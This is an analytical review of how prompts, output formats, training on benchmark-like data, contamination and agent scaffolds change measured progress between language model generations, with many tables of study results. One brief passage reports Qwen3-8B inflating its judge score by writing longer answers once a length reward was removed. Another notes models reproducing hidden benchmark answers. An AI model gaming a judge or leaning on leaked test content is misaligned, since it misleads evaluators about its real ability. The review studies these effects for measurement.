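| Contrastive chain of thought | The same request, two good examples and two wrong explanations | 88.3 | 90.3 | +2.0 |
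| Program of thought (adapted) | A request to reason step by step in code | 75.7 | 80.0 | +4.3 |

GPT-4o solves five fewer tasks than GPT-3.5 with one prompt and four more with another. If each model gets its best prompt, GPT-4o is ahead by 0.3 tasks. A developer who had tested GPT-3.5 with the zero-shot prompt and GPT-4o with the contrastive one would have reported a gain of 8.7 tasks, or 4.4 percentage points. Kitagawa's method attributes 1.5 of those tasks to the model and 7.2 to the prompt. The gap between the models changes by only one task between these two prompts, so using the same prompt for both models would have removed nearly all of the error.

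The test is too small to confirm the interaction that the few-shot result suggests. When two models attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails help show which is better. If there are k of these, the difference in tasks solved has a standard error of about √k, or 5 tasks when k is 25. Even if GPT-3.5 had solved five tasks that GPT-4o failed, and GPT-4o had solved none that GPT-3.5 failed, chance would produce a result that one-sided about one time in sixteen. None of the five matched gains can be distinguished from zero.

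Khojah and colleagues (2025), whose study Rudyk and colleagues partly replicated, had already tested GPT-4o on these 195 tasks with three of the prompts. It solved 47.7% of them zero-shot in the original study and 42.3% in the replication. With worked examples, it solved 51.6% and 43.6%. GPT-4o's scores in the two studies differed by 10 to 16 tasks, more than the difference that the change from GPT-3.5 made under any prompt. The replication added a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, but the cause of the gap is unclear.

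Rudyk and colleagues conclude that newer GPT models benefit less from elaborate prompts, but the evidence comes mainly from one technique. The advantage of worked examples shrank from 8.3 tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2.3 with GPT-4o, while the advantage of the contrastive prompt grew slightly, from 6.7 to 7.7. Both models are also old, since OpenAI released the first in 2023 and the second in 2024.

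The other two pairs show different patterns. The figures are again matched gains in tasks.

| Prompt | Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B to Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | +0.7 | +11.7 |
| Few-shot | +6.3 | +13.7 |
| Chain of thought | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Contrastive chain of thought | +9.0 | +17.0 |
| Program of thought (adapted) | −1.0 | +3.0 |

The older Qwen model solved about four fewer tasks when the prompt contained worked examples, while the newer one solved more. Good prompting therefore became more useful with the newer model. A zero-shot test would have shown almost no progress between the two, while one with contrastive prompts would have shown a gain of 4.6 points.

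In the Mistral pair, asking the models to reason step by step raised the older model's score by 6.7 tasks and lowered the newer one's by 3.0. This is the largest interaction in the study, but the newer model, Mistral Large, has about 123 billion parameters and the older one has 7 billion, so the difference may be due more to size than to age.

All these figures probably understate the effect of prompts, because Rudyk and colleagues dropped 23 tasks on which at least one attempt had produced no usable code.

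### Markdown for one model, JSON for another

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) found larger interactions in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, an earlier test of OpenAI's models. They put the same instructions, examples and questions into plain text, Markdown (which marks headings with symbols), and YAML and JSON (two formats for structured data). The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU and of working programs on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The two GPT-4 versions date from June and November 2023.

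| Format | MMLU: GPT-3.5 | MMLU: GPT-4, June | MMLU: GPT-4, November | HumanEval: GPT-3.5 | HumanEval: GPT-4, June | HumanEval: GPT-4, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 54.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 40.2 | 76.2 | 82.9 |
| Markdown | 50.0 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 54.3 | 75.6 | 86.6 |
| YAML | 56.4 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 42.7 | 68.3 | 85.4 |
| JSON | 59.7 | 77.8 | 73.9 | 59.8 | 22.0 | 86.6 |

On MMLU, the gain from GPT-3.5 to the November version of GPT-4 was 31 points in Markdown and 14 in JSON. JSON was the best of the four formats for GPT-3.5 and the worst for both versions of GPT-4. On a third task, finding names in financial documents, YAML was the worst format for GPT-3.5 and the best for GPT-4.

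The June version of GPT-4 scored 22.0 with the JSON prompt (last row) because it usually wrote out its reasoning and then stopped without writing any code. The November version did not have this problem, so the gain from five months of development appears to be 65 points with the JSON prompt and 7 with plain text.

He et al. concluded that larger models are more robust to prompt format. But their measure divides the variation between formats by the model's average score, which makes any high-scoring model look more robust. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst formats was 9.7 points for GPT-3.5, 3.5 for the June version of GPT-4 and 7.3 for the November version. Both GPT-4 versions were less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 on this benchmark, but the newer one was more sensitive than the older one.

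### Punctuation matters less to large models

The trend is clearer for small layout changes. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) varied separators, capitalization and option labels, much as Sclar and colleagues did with FormatSpread. It tested two small open-weight models and two of the leading models of early 2025 on ten of its tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation across layouts | Best layout minus worst |
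|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 5.8 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

GPT-4.1 was barely more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on these tasks, yet its scores varied about a sixth as much. A ceiling effect can't explain that difference, so large models do seem to be less affected by layout. With 1,000 questions per task, drawing separate random samples of questions would make GPT-4.1's score vary by about 1.5 points. Its standard deviation across layouts was only 1.0, so layout is unlikely to have had a strong effect on its score. On a few individual tasks, though, the two large models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points.

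These four models came out within about nine months of one another, so the comparison is between small and large models, not old and new ones. Larger models are also not always more stable across prompts. Sadrieh cites a test by Cao and colleagues (2024) in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat to 15.6 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

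Training probably matters more. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that chat models were less sensitive than the base models they were built from. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, tended to be more sensitive than ordinary models of the same family. Adding one worked example to the prompt also sharply reduced sensitivity.

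Sadrieh showed that developers can train models directly for stability across phrasings. Different phrasings of an instruction often pull a model's parameters in opposite directions during training, and a method that resolves these conflicts nearly halved the variation on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy. A developer who adopted such a method would make the next generation of models less sensitive to phrasing but no more knowledgeable.

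Greater stability in new models does not make a fixed prompt safe for comparing them with old ones. If the two models' scores vary across prompts with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and r is the correlation between them, the matched gain varies with a standard deviation of

√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

For Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 on a typical task, this error is between 4.2 and 6.2 points, whatever the correlation. For DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1, it is at most 2.5 points. The less stable model largely determines the error. One sensible layout is therefore probably enough to compare two large chat models from 2025 or later on a broad benchmark, but it is not enough if either model is small, is a base model or dates from 2023.

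### Do elaborate prompts now do harm?

A popular claim is that detailed instructions used to help models but now reduce the accuracy of the best ones. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested this on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. One prompt only asked the model to think step by step. The other told it to act as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and not to use outside common sense. On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 93% with the simple prompt and 97% with the strict one. A model that Khan calls GPT-5 scored 99% with the simple prompt and 97% with the strict one, and on 1,317 problems it scored 96.4% and 94.0%, respectively.

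It is unclear which model produced the second set of scores. Khan calls it "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", but that date is ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5. He also reports running it at temperature 0, whereas *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes GPT-5's temperature as "fixed to 1 by design".

The GPT-4o half of the comparison is also weak. A difference of four problems in 100 could easily be chance, and Khan did not run GPT-4o on the full set. One of his examples of a GPT-4o error ends in the correct answer. The study therefore can't establish that the effect of the strict prompt reversed between generations.

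*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) provides better evidence. It re-ran ten techniques for improving AI-written code on four models. Some were prompts, and others had the model revise its work or pass it to an automated reviewer. On the two strongest models, almost every technique lowered the share of correct programs on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, by up to 9.9 points. On programming contests held after the models' training ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

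Scores on HumanEval+ are near the ceiling, and the models have probably seen its problems in training, so changing the familiar wording can only lower scores there. Kadam also found that weaker models gained more from the techniques in absolute terms. Many elaborate prompts therefore seem to have become useless for strong models rather than harmful.

*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that asking models to think step by step brought modest average gains to ordinary models and almost none to reasoning models, which took 20% to 80% longer to answer when asked to do so. In a study by Aali and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 Mini gained less than half as much from optimised prompts as the average model. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes a test of six models on graduate-level questions, in which telling a model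 to act as an expert gave no consistent improvement.

### Models that reason without being asked

These results could mean that new models no longer need to reason in writing, or that they do it whether or not the prompt asks. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, separated the two explanations with 36 models. Each model answered the same questions in three ways:

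- **With reasoning:** the prompt asked it to think step by step.
- **Direct answer requested:** the prompt asked for the final answer without any working.
- **Direct answer forced:** the testers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut it off after at most 16 more tokens.

Many models ignored the request for a direct answer. Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models, gave long answers to 79% of the questions from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, even with its reasoning mode switched off. Asking it to reason raised its score by 2.7 points compared with requesting a direct answer, but by 16.0 points compared with forcing one.

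A simple formula connects the two figures. If w is the share of requested answers that run long, and long answers are about as good as those with full reasoning, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 measured. So the model still depended heavily on written reasoning, but there was less need to ask for it.

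Whether testers request or force direct answers changes which models appear to benefit from reasoning. On MATH-500, when testers only requested direct answers for the comparison, models that were more accurate without reasoning gained barely more from it than weaker ones. When testers forced direct answers, each extra point of accuracy without reasoning went with about one extra point of gain. A study that only requests direct answers will therefore tend to report that strong models no longer benefit from reasoning, when many of them are reasoning in both conditions.

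The effect of examples also changed direction. Five examples that showed only answers lowered the models' average GSM8K score by 5.7 points when the testers asked the models to answer directly, but raised it by 2.9 points when the testers forced the models to answer directly. The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning without being asked, cutting the share of long answers from 44% to 4%.

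This suggests another possible reason why worked examples helped GPT-4o only a little. It may have learned as much from them as GPT-3.5 did but also lost some useful reasoning. Nobody has checked this on the coding tasks, where the examples may work differently.

Ariel and colleagues tested 24 prompt templates and found that ordinary wording mattered little. When models were ranked by how much they gained from reasoning, two random templates put 92% to 96% of model pairs in the same order. Switching between requested and forced answers reversed about one pair in five, and reversals also occurred among the 14 models released in 2025 or later. Wording had a large effect only when it changed whether models reasoned. Rephrasing the sentence that asked for the final answer reversed 13% of pairs on GSM8K when answers were requested and 1% when they were forced.

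Long answers may also have affected the results in *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 12 models with public weights, three successive generations each from the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma lines, on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and safety. With the same three prompts for every model, scores rose or fell by an average of 8.00 points from one generation to the next. Random error alone would have produced an average change of about 2.22 points. Of the 40 changes, 19 (47.5%) were declines.

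The result is a good reason to test each new release instead of reusing its predecessor's score. It doesn't show whether the generations reacted differently to the prompts, because Fan and colleagues analysed only the average across the three prompts. One prompt asked for reasoning, but no answer could exceed 64 tokens, so a wordier model might have run out of tokens before reaching its conclusion.

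Accuracy on the truthfulness test fell from 51.3% for Qwen2 to 24.7% for Qwen2.5, which could be a real decline or a problem of this kind. Fan and colleagues did not keep the answers to individual questions, so nobody can check which. The study also used only 200 questions per benchmark, changed four of the five benchmarks from their standard form, and included no model above 12 billion parameters.

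### Interactions at the frontier

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, argues that prompt sensitivity has changed form rather than disappeared. Later models may not need carefully chosen examples, but they can still react to the requested output format, how the conversation is divided into turns, or which tools are available.

Models can still differ widely in how much they react to prompts. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested agents with three kinds of system prompt and measured how safely they used their tools. Scores ranged from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 95% for a Claude model. But some of the prompts stressed safety and others encouraged tool use, so they differed in content as well as format, and a model that follows instructions should respond to such differences.

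*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) comes closer to a pure change of format. It measured accuracy on two sets of tasks, using a prompt with ten worked examples, and then added meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler says nothing about the question, but it gives the model more tokens to process before it answers. The results for two successive versions of Claude Opus were:

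| Task set and prompt | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Matched gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, no filler | 45.8 | 61.7 | +15.9 |
| First set, filler | 57.0 | 91.7 | +34.7 |
| Second set, no filler | 71.8 | 65.7 | −6.1 |
| Second set, filler | 81.8 | 72.8 | −9.0 |

On the first set, the filler more than doubled the newer version's lead. On the second, the older version stayed ahead with or without the filler, and the small change in its lead could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's scores barely changed with the filler, rising 3.0 points on one set and falling 2.3 on the other.

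The 34.7 may be too high. Testers could not write the opening of Opus 4.6's reply to force an immediate answer, as they could with Opus 4.5, and the paper warns that this may have affected which of Opus 4.6's answers counted. But if even half of the difference is real, a string of irrelevant numbers changed the measured progress between the two releases by more than 9 points, several times the effect of a layout change on GPT-4.1.

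## Do newer models gain from training on the test's format?

A change of format can help one model generation more than another because one has trained on the new format. The web pages used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, seldom look like a benchmark question with four labelled options and the word "Answer:" at the end. From late 2023, developers described adding more benchmark-like text to pretraining. Qwen 1.5 and OLMo 1.7 trained on instructions paired with responses, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training text by testing how different mixes affected benchmark scores.

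Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call these practices "training on the test task". They don't regard it as cheating, since a developer has good reasons to want a model that answers questions well. But this training means a newer model may score higher partly because the test is familiar.

### Practising the format and seeing the questions

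Contamination is a different problem, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data, as if a student had seen the exam in advance. Training on the test task is more like practicing on many exams of the same kind, which gives a student an advantage even on unpublished questions.

Contamination does happen. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports base models that reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. In one music task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four vocal ranges that a hidden test checked, although the instructions did not mention them.

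Checks for contamination usually miss the effect of practice because they keep the format the same. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on competition mathematics problems with the same calculations but new inputs, to detect familiarity with particular problems. A model that had practised this kind of problem would keep its advantage on the new versions. *OpenGameEval* (2026) compared nine pairs of older and newer models on programming tasks in a game engine, some public since October 2025 and others only since April 2026. The newer models did not gain detectably more on the tasks that had been public longer, though the uncertainty was wide. This is some evidence that leaked tasks did not inflate the newer models' scores, but those models could have benefited equally on both sets from practice with similar programming work.

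### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with public weights, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention the new practices. Newer models often use more computing power in training, so the researchers estimated each model's compute as about 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted this equation:

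accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from random guessing, C is the training compute, and c is the level of log compute below which models only guess. Above that level, accuracy rises with log compute at the rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

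The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, and some that had been guessing made double-digit improvements.

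| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' advantage before practice | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Advantage after equal practice | About 0 | About 0 |
| Older models' gain from one round of practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |

The last row comes from an experiment on the older models alone. Training copies of them on the practice data produced gaps between the copies and the originals that were slightly larger than those between generations, and further training of both closed the gaps again. The trained copies also closely resembled newer models. A classifier given only a model's compute and score could distinguish newer models from older ones without this training 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. With the trained copies, it was right about 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

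The main result also held when the researchers moved the dividing date two months earlier or later, and when they gave the newer models the most favourable learning rate they could find. Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the newer ones started 6.3 points ahead on MMLU and 15.4 points ahead on GSM8K, but these leads again disappeared after practice.

The estimate of about zero remaining advantage is more certain for MMLU than for GSM8K. In a separate analysis, the remaining advantage was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The 95% interval for GSM8K therefore extends about 6 points either side of zero, so as much as a third of the original gap could remain.

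### Changing the questions instead of the models

Fine-tuning changes a model, so fine-tuning alone cannot show whether the older models lacked practice with the format or knowledge of the subject. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also kept the models fixed and changed the format. They recast ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which testers had normally scored by completions, as multiple-choice questions answered by letter, and they scored MMLU by completions. The table gives the newer models' advantage at equal compute, in points.

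| Benchmark | Completions | Letters | Letters, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | None | 12.0 | None |
| HellaSwag | None | 11.4 | None |
| MMLU | None | 7.3 | None |

"None" means a difference of at most 1.4 points that was not statistically significant. The interaction between format and generation on ARC-Challenge is therefore about 12 points. The published scores of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B fit this pattern.

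This is the best evidence that format matters, because no model received extra training between the first two columns. It also makes contamination an unlikely explanation, since merely memorising MMLU questions would not put newer models ahead on ARC and HellaSwag once those tests used letters.

Still, newer models may know more than older ones even if they show no advantage with completions. Lee and colleagues found that completions are a poor format for MMLU even with later models, and a format that lowers every score makes differences in knowledge harder to detect. Letters are just as poor a format for HellaSwag, so the 11-point advantage there partly reflects skill at an awkward task.

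MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, but most of the practice questions had four, so the models had rarely practised answering E to J. Practice reduced the newer models' advantage only from 3.6 points to 2.4 on the original questions, but from 4.9 to 1.6 when the researchers removed six wrong options from each question. If practice had mainly taught the subject matter, the number of options should have made little difference.

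The newer models' advantage was smaller to begin with on four other benchmarks. Practice removed almost all of it on GPQA and on MuSR, a reasoning test, where it had been about 1.5 points. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 2.5 points to 1.5. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, it fell only from 1.6 to 1.3 and remained statistically significant. The practice problems contained much less mathematical notation than MATH does, which may explain why practice had little effect there, but the newer models may also have been better at mathematics.

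### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if it appears only in models above a certain size. Performance on MMLU looked like an example, because models scored at chance until their training compute reached about 10²² operations and improved quickly after that. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models on multiple-choice questions and checked whether this threshold changed.

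| Practice questions | Compute at which scores rise above chance | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The threshold fell by a factor of 23, from roughly the scale of a 7-billion-parameter model to that of a 410-million-parameter model. Accuracy also became almost linear in the logarithm of compute. On GSM8K, the threshold fell by a factor of 17, though this took 320,000 practice problems.

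An earlier explanation was that all-or-nothing marking makes smooth improvement look like a jump, because a model gets no credit for putting more probability on the right answer until that answer overtakes the others. But MMLU scores still rose sharply when the researchers used the Brier score, which gives credit for partial confidence, and they rose smoothly when the models answered by completion. Much of what seemed to emerge on MMLU was therefore the ability to answer by letter.

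The threshold can also distort comparisons between models. Pythia models of every size scored no better than chance on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5 looked far better. After equal training on the test's format, the two families followed much the same trend.

### Format or skill?

If two models score equally after the same fine-tuning, the training may have taught the weaker model the test's format, or it may have improved the skill being tested. Similarly, if two pupils with different algebra marks get equal marks after the same intensive course, the weaker pupil may have needed practice with the exam or may have learned some algebra.

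For MMLU, format is the more plausible explanation. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that the practice questions are mostly about reading comprehension, which would not teach a model much law or chemistry. Recasting the questions also gave the same result without any training. The format explanation has no such support for GSM8K. The practice set was 600,000 maths problems, from which a model could learn to do arithmetic in several steps, and nobody recast the test in another format. The 19-point gap is good evidence that newer models had more training on problems like these, but the whole gap should not be attributed to format.

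Developers who choose training text with benchmarks in mind may be teaching models subject matter as well as the test's format. Apple researchers tested this in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They ranked web documents by their similarity to examples from benchmarks' training sets, removed overlaps with the test questions, and trained new models on the highest-ranked documents. When they selected documents for ten standard benchmarks, the models matched the scores achieved with the best existing selection methods, using 35% to 55% of the compute.

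The choice of target strongly affected scores. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on documents similar to MMLU questions scored 53.0% on MMLU and 50.8% on HellaSwag. The same model trained on documents similar to HellaSwag scored 28.7% on MMLU, close to chance, and 61.5% on HellaSwag. The selected documents were ordinary web text that only moderately resembled the questions, so the first model may have learned more facts as well as a more suitable style.

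The same study shows how a benchmark gain can overstate general progress even when no test questions have leaked. With longer training, the model aimed at the ten benchmarks scored 1.7 points higher on them than a model trained with a standard selection method (66.5% against 64.8%), but it scored 2.1 points lower on other benchmarks (44.2% against 46.3%).

### Later tests of the adjustment

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They reasoned that if unequal practice distorts scores, equalizing it should make benchmarks rank models more similarly. The average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put roughly 76% of model pairs in the same order before practice and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs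 of benchmarks.

But Zhang and colleagues' models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and size probably accounts for much of the agreement. The study therefore confirms that unequal practice disrupts rankings, but it doesn't show that older and newer models are equal once they have had the same practice. Zhang and colleagues also keep the ordinary test for judging how well a model works as released, and use their adjusted score to measure its potential after further training.

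Wang and Heckel, from a different research group, replaced fine-tuning with a method that needs almost no practice data. A model first goes through reinforcement learning on a single question and its answer. It then answers each test question many times and is rewarded for its most frequent answer, without any use of the correct answers. They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to reason better. Those versions' reported lead over the base model, which averaged 27 points, almost disappeared.

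The change is clearest in a small Llama model. Its base version scored 0.6% on MATH500, and a version trained to reason scored 50.0%. After the adjustment, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The base version could hardly have learned that much mathematics from one worked problem and its own majority votes, so it must already have had considerable ability that the ordinary test did not reveal.

The comparison is flawed because the scores before the adjustment came from other researchers' papers, so the prompts and token limits may also have changed. Wang and Heckel limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which may have held back models that reason at length. Rewarding the majority answer does more than teach a layout, because it also makes a model more consistent. One group of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead, which suggests that these models, trained on the output of a much stronger model, had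 gained real skill.

Wang and Heckel also found a weakness in the original adjustment. They fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. When an evaluator uses fine-tuning to equalise two generations, the choice of practice data can therefore matter as much as the choice of prompt.

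### A benchmark where format explains little

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with a test of practical instructions. Their benchmark has 7,000 tasks on 14 topics, such as cooking and law. The model receives a goal, a list of resources and a required number of steps, and must write one short sentence per step. A judge model checks for any mistake that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. Reinforcement learning on similar tasks raised the scores of three models by 10 to 13 points. The researchers also checked whether the models had merely learned the required format.

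For their main check, they took copies of OLMo 3 7B from different points in its pretraining and gave each the same two further stages of training. If the gains came from format, a barely pretrained copy should have gained about as much as a fully pretrained one.

| Further training | Gain after 10% of pretraining | Gain after all of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating sample answers | Between 3.4 and 5.4 at every point | Between 3.4 and 5.4 at every point |
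| Reinforcement learning | 3.6 | 20.3 |

Learning a format would produce a small, steady gain like the one from imitation. The gain from reinforcement learning depended heavily on what the model had already learned, so format is unlikely to explain most of it. But the difference could also arise because reinforcement learning rewards success, and a weak model that rarely writes a usable procedure has fewer successes to learn from, whether it is learning the format or something else.

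Chang and colleagues planned a second check on the same principle. A format learned on one topic should help on all the others. They trained Qwen3-8B on all 14 topics, on science alone, or on food alone, and its overall score rose by 10.1, 9.4 and 5.6 points respectively. Training on science helped almost as much as training on all the topics, but that gain could have come from learning either the format or a general planning skill. Training on food raised the food score by 8.1 points and the science score by only 1.9, a gap that learning the format cannot easily explain.

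The clearest evidence comes from counts of formatting errors during pretraining, which show that OLMo 3 32B learned the basic format long before it stopped improving on the benchmark. After 5% of its pretraining, the model wrote the wrong number of steps in only 2.4% of its answers. By the end, this had fallen to 0.6%, while its benchmark score had risen from 13.3% to 32.3%.

When the researchers left out a reward for keeping answers close to the reference length, however, Qwen3-8B's answers grew to about one and a half times that length and its score rose to 67.0%, compared with 48.6% with the reward. So step counts and numbering are only part of what a model can learn about pleasing a judge.

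### What equal compute leaves out

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found no advantage for newer models at equal compute, but a newer model can still score higher if it was trained with more compute. By the researchers' formula, Llama 3 8B used about 8.6 times as much training compute as Llama 2 7B, so their equation predicts a higher score for Llama 3 8B even if θ, the advantage at equal compute, is zero. Someone who asks how much AI has improved usually wants to include the gain from added compute.

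Comparing models at equal training compute also misses a gain in efficiency. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which had used a similar amount of training compute, but the newer model has about a ninth as many parameters, so it is much cheaper to run. Some progress also remained in the best scores at equal compute. After equal practice, the area between the older models' best results and those of all models shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

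The sample also limits the conclusion. The newest of the 56 models date from mid-2024, and none of the newer group had more than 20 billion parameters. Extending the study to today's leading models would require permission to fine-tune them and a large budget. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on high-end processors, while testing them took 400 hours. In the paper's first version, from 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also conceded that suitable practice data may be unavailable, and that evaluators could hardly correct for training on a developer's private data.

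More recent models seem to have gained much more than familiarity with a format. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that later generations solved a larger share of tasks on all six of its benchmarks, with the largest effects in research-level mathematics and cybersecurity. The tasks that only newer models could solve also tended to be harder. Practice with a format is a poor explanation for solving harder tasks in particular, because it can help a model express only the solutions it can already find.

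Practice may still inflate some of these scores in a way that has little to do with letters and completions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes MaxxBench, a test in which models did well on familiar benchmark tasks but much worse after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. A model can become used to a whole type of programming task, including its tools and the usual way of checking the result, and rewording the prompt would not remove that advantage.

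## Agents: how much comes from scaffolds, tools and inference budgets?

Programming tasks like those usually take many steps, so testers give them to agents, which are models that can act and see the results. An agent's score depends on its scaffold, tools and inference budget as well as on the wording of the task.

A scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. The scaffold also controls how often the model may retry and what happens when the conversation becomes too long for the model to read.

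Tools provide information or calculations that the model can't reliably produce alone. The inference budget runs out faster than you would expect from the length of the visible text, because the model rereads the conversation at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 20 steps uses 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens.

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of coding agents, has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes to the code pass hidden tests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the problems in a minimal scaffold, 63.2% in one with more tools and 63.7% in its developer's own scaffold.

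The gap is larger for an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that it solved about 33% of the problems in the researchers' simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it. The best scaffolds usually gave the model more computing power and more tools. Many were also tailored to the benchmark, with separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests, for example. The researchers therefore made two forecasts. The "low-elicitation" forecast used only scores from their own scaffold, which kept the scaffold fixed but made the forecast conservative. The "high-elicitation" forecast added the best public results, which track what AI can actually do but nearly always come from different scaffolds.

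### Three scaffolds on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared scaffolds under more controlled conditions. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. With the models' reasoning modes switched off, Starace gave five models three attempts at each of 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2).

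The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between thinking and acting. The second gives the same model three roles in turn: a planner, an actor and a rater that decides whether the answer is good enough. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out. The table gives each model's Level 2 accuracy in per cent and the gap between its best and worst scaffolds in percentage points.

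| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Gap, Level 2 | Gap, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

Starace predicted that the gap would shrink as models became more capable. Among the three Claude models, it did on Level 1, but on Level 2 the most capable model, Opus, had the largest gap. Starace concludes that better models will not necessarily depend less on their scaffolds.

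This conclusion is weaker than the table suggests, because the ReAct scaffold also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of the other two scaffolds' search tool, and it had no text editor. The other two had identical tools, and the Level 2 gap between them was 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, the pattern Starace had predicted. The gap was 10.9 points for Gemini and 4.3 for GPT-5.5. Much of the 28-point gap for Opus could therefore come from the tools.

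The table also leaves out 314 Claude runs that a software fault ended early. Counting them as failures reduces the gap for Opus on Level 2 from 28 points to 14. The fault occurred in runs so long that the software had removed earlier web addresses from the conversation. Those runs were probably on harder questions, so leaving them out may inflate the scores of the two planning scaffolds. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

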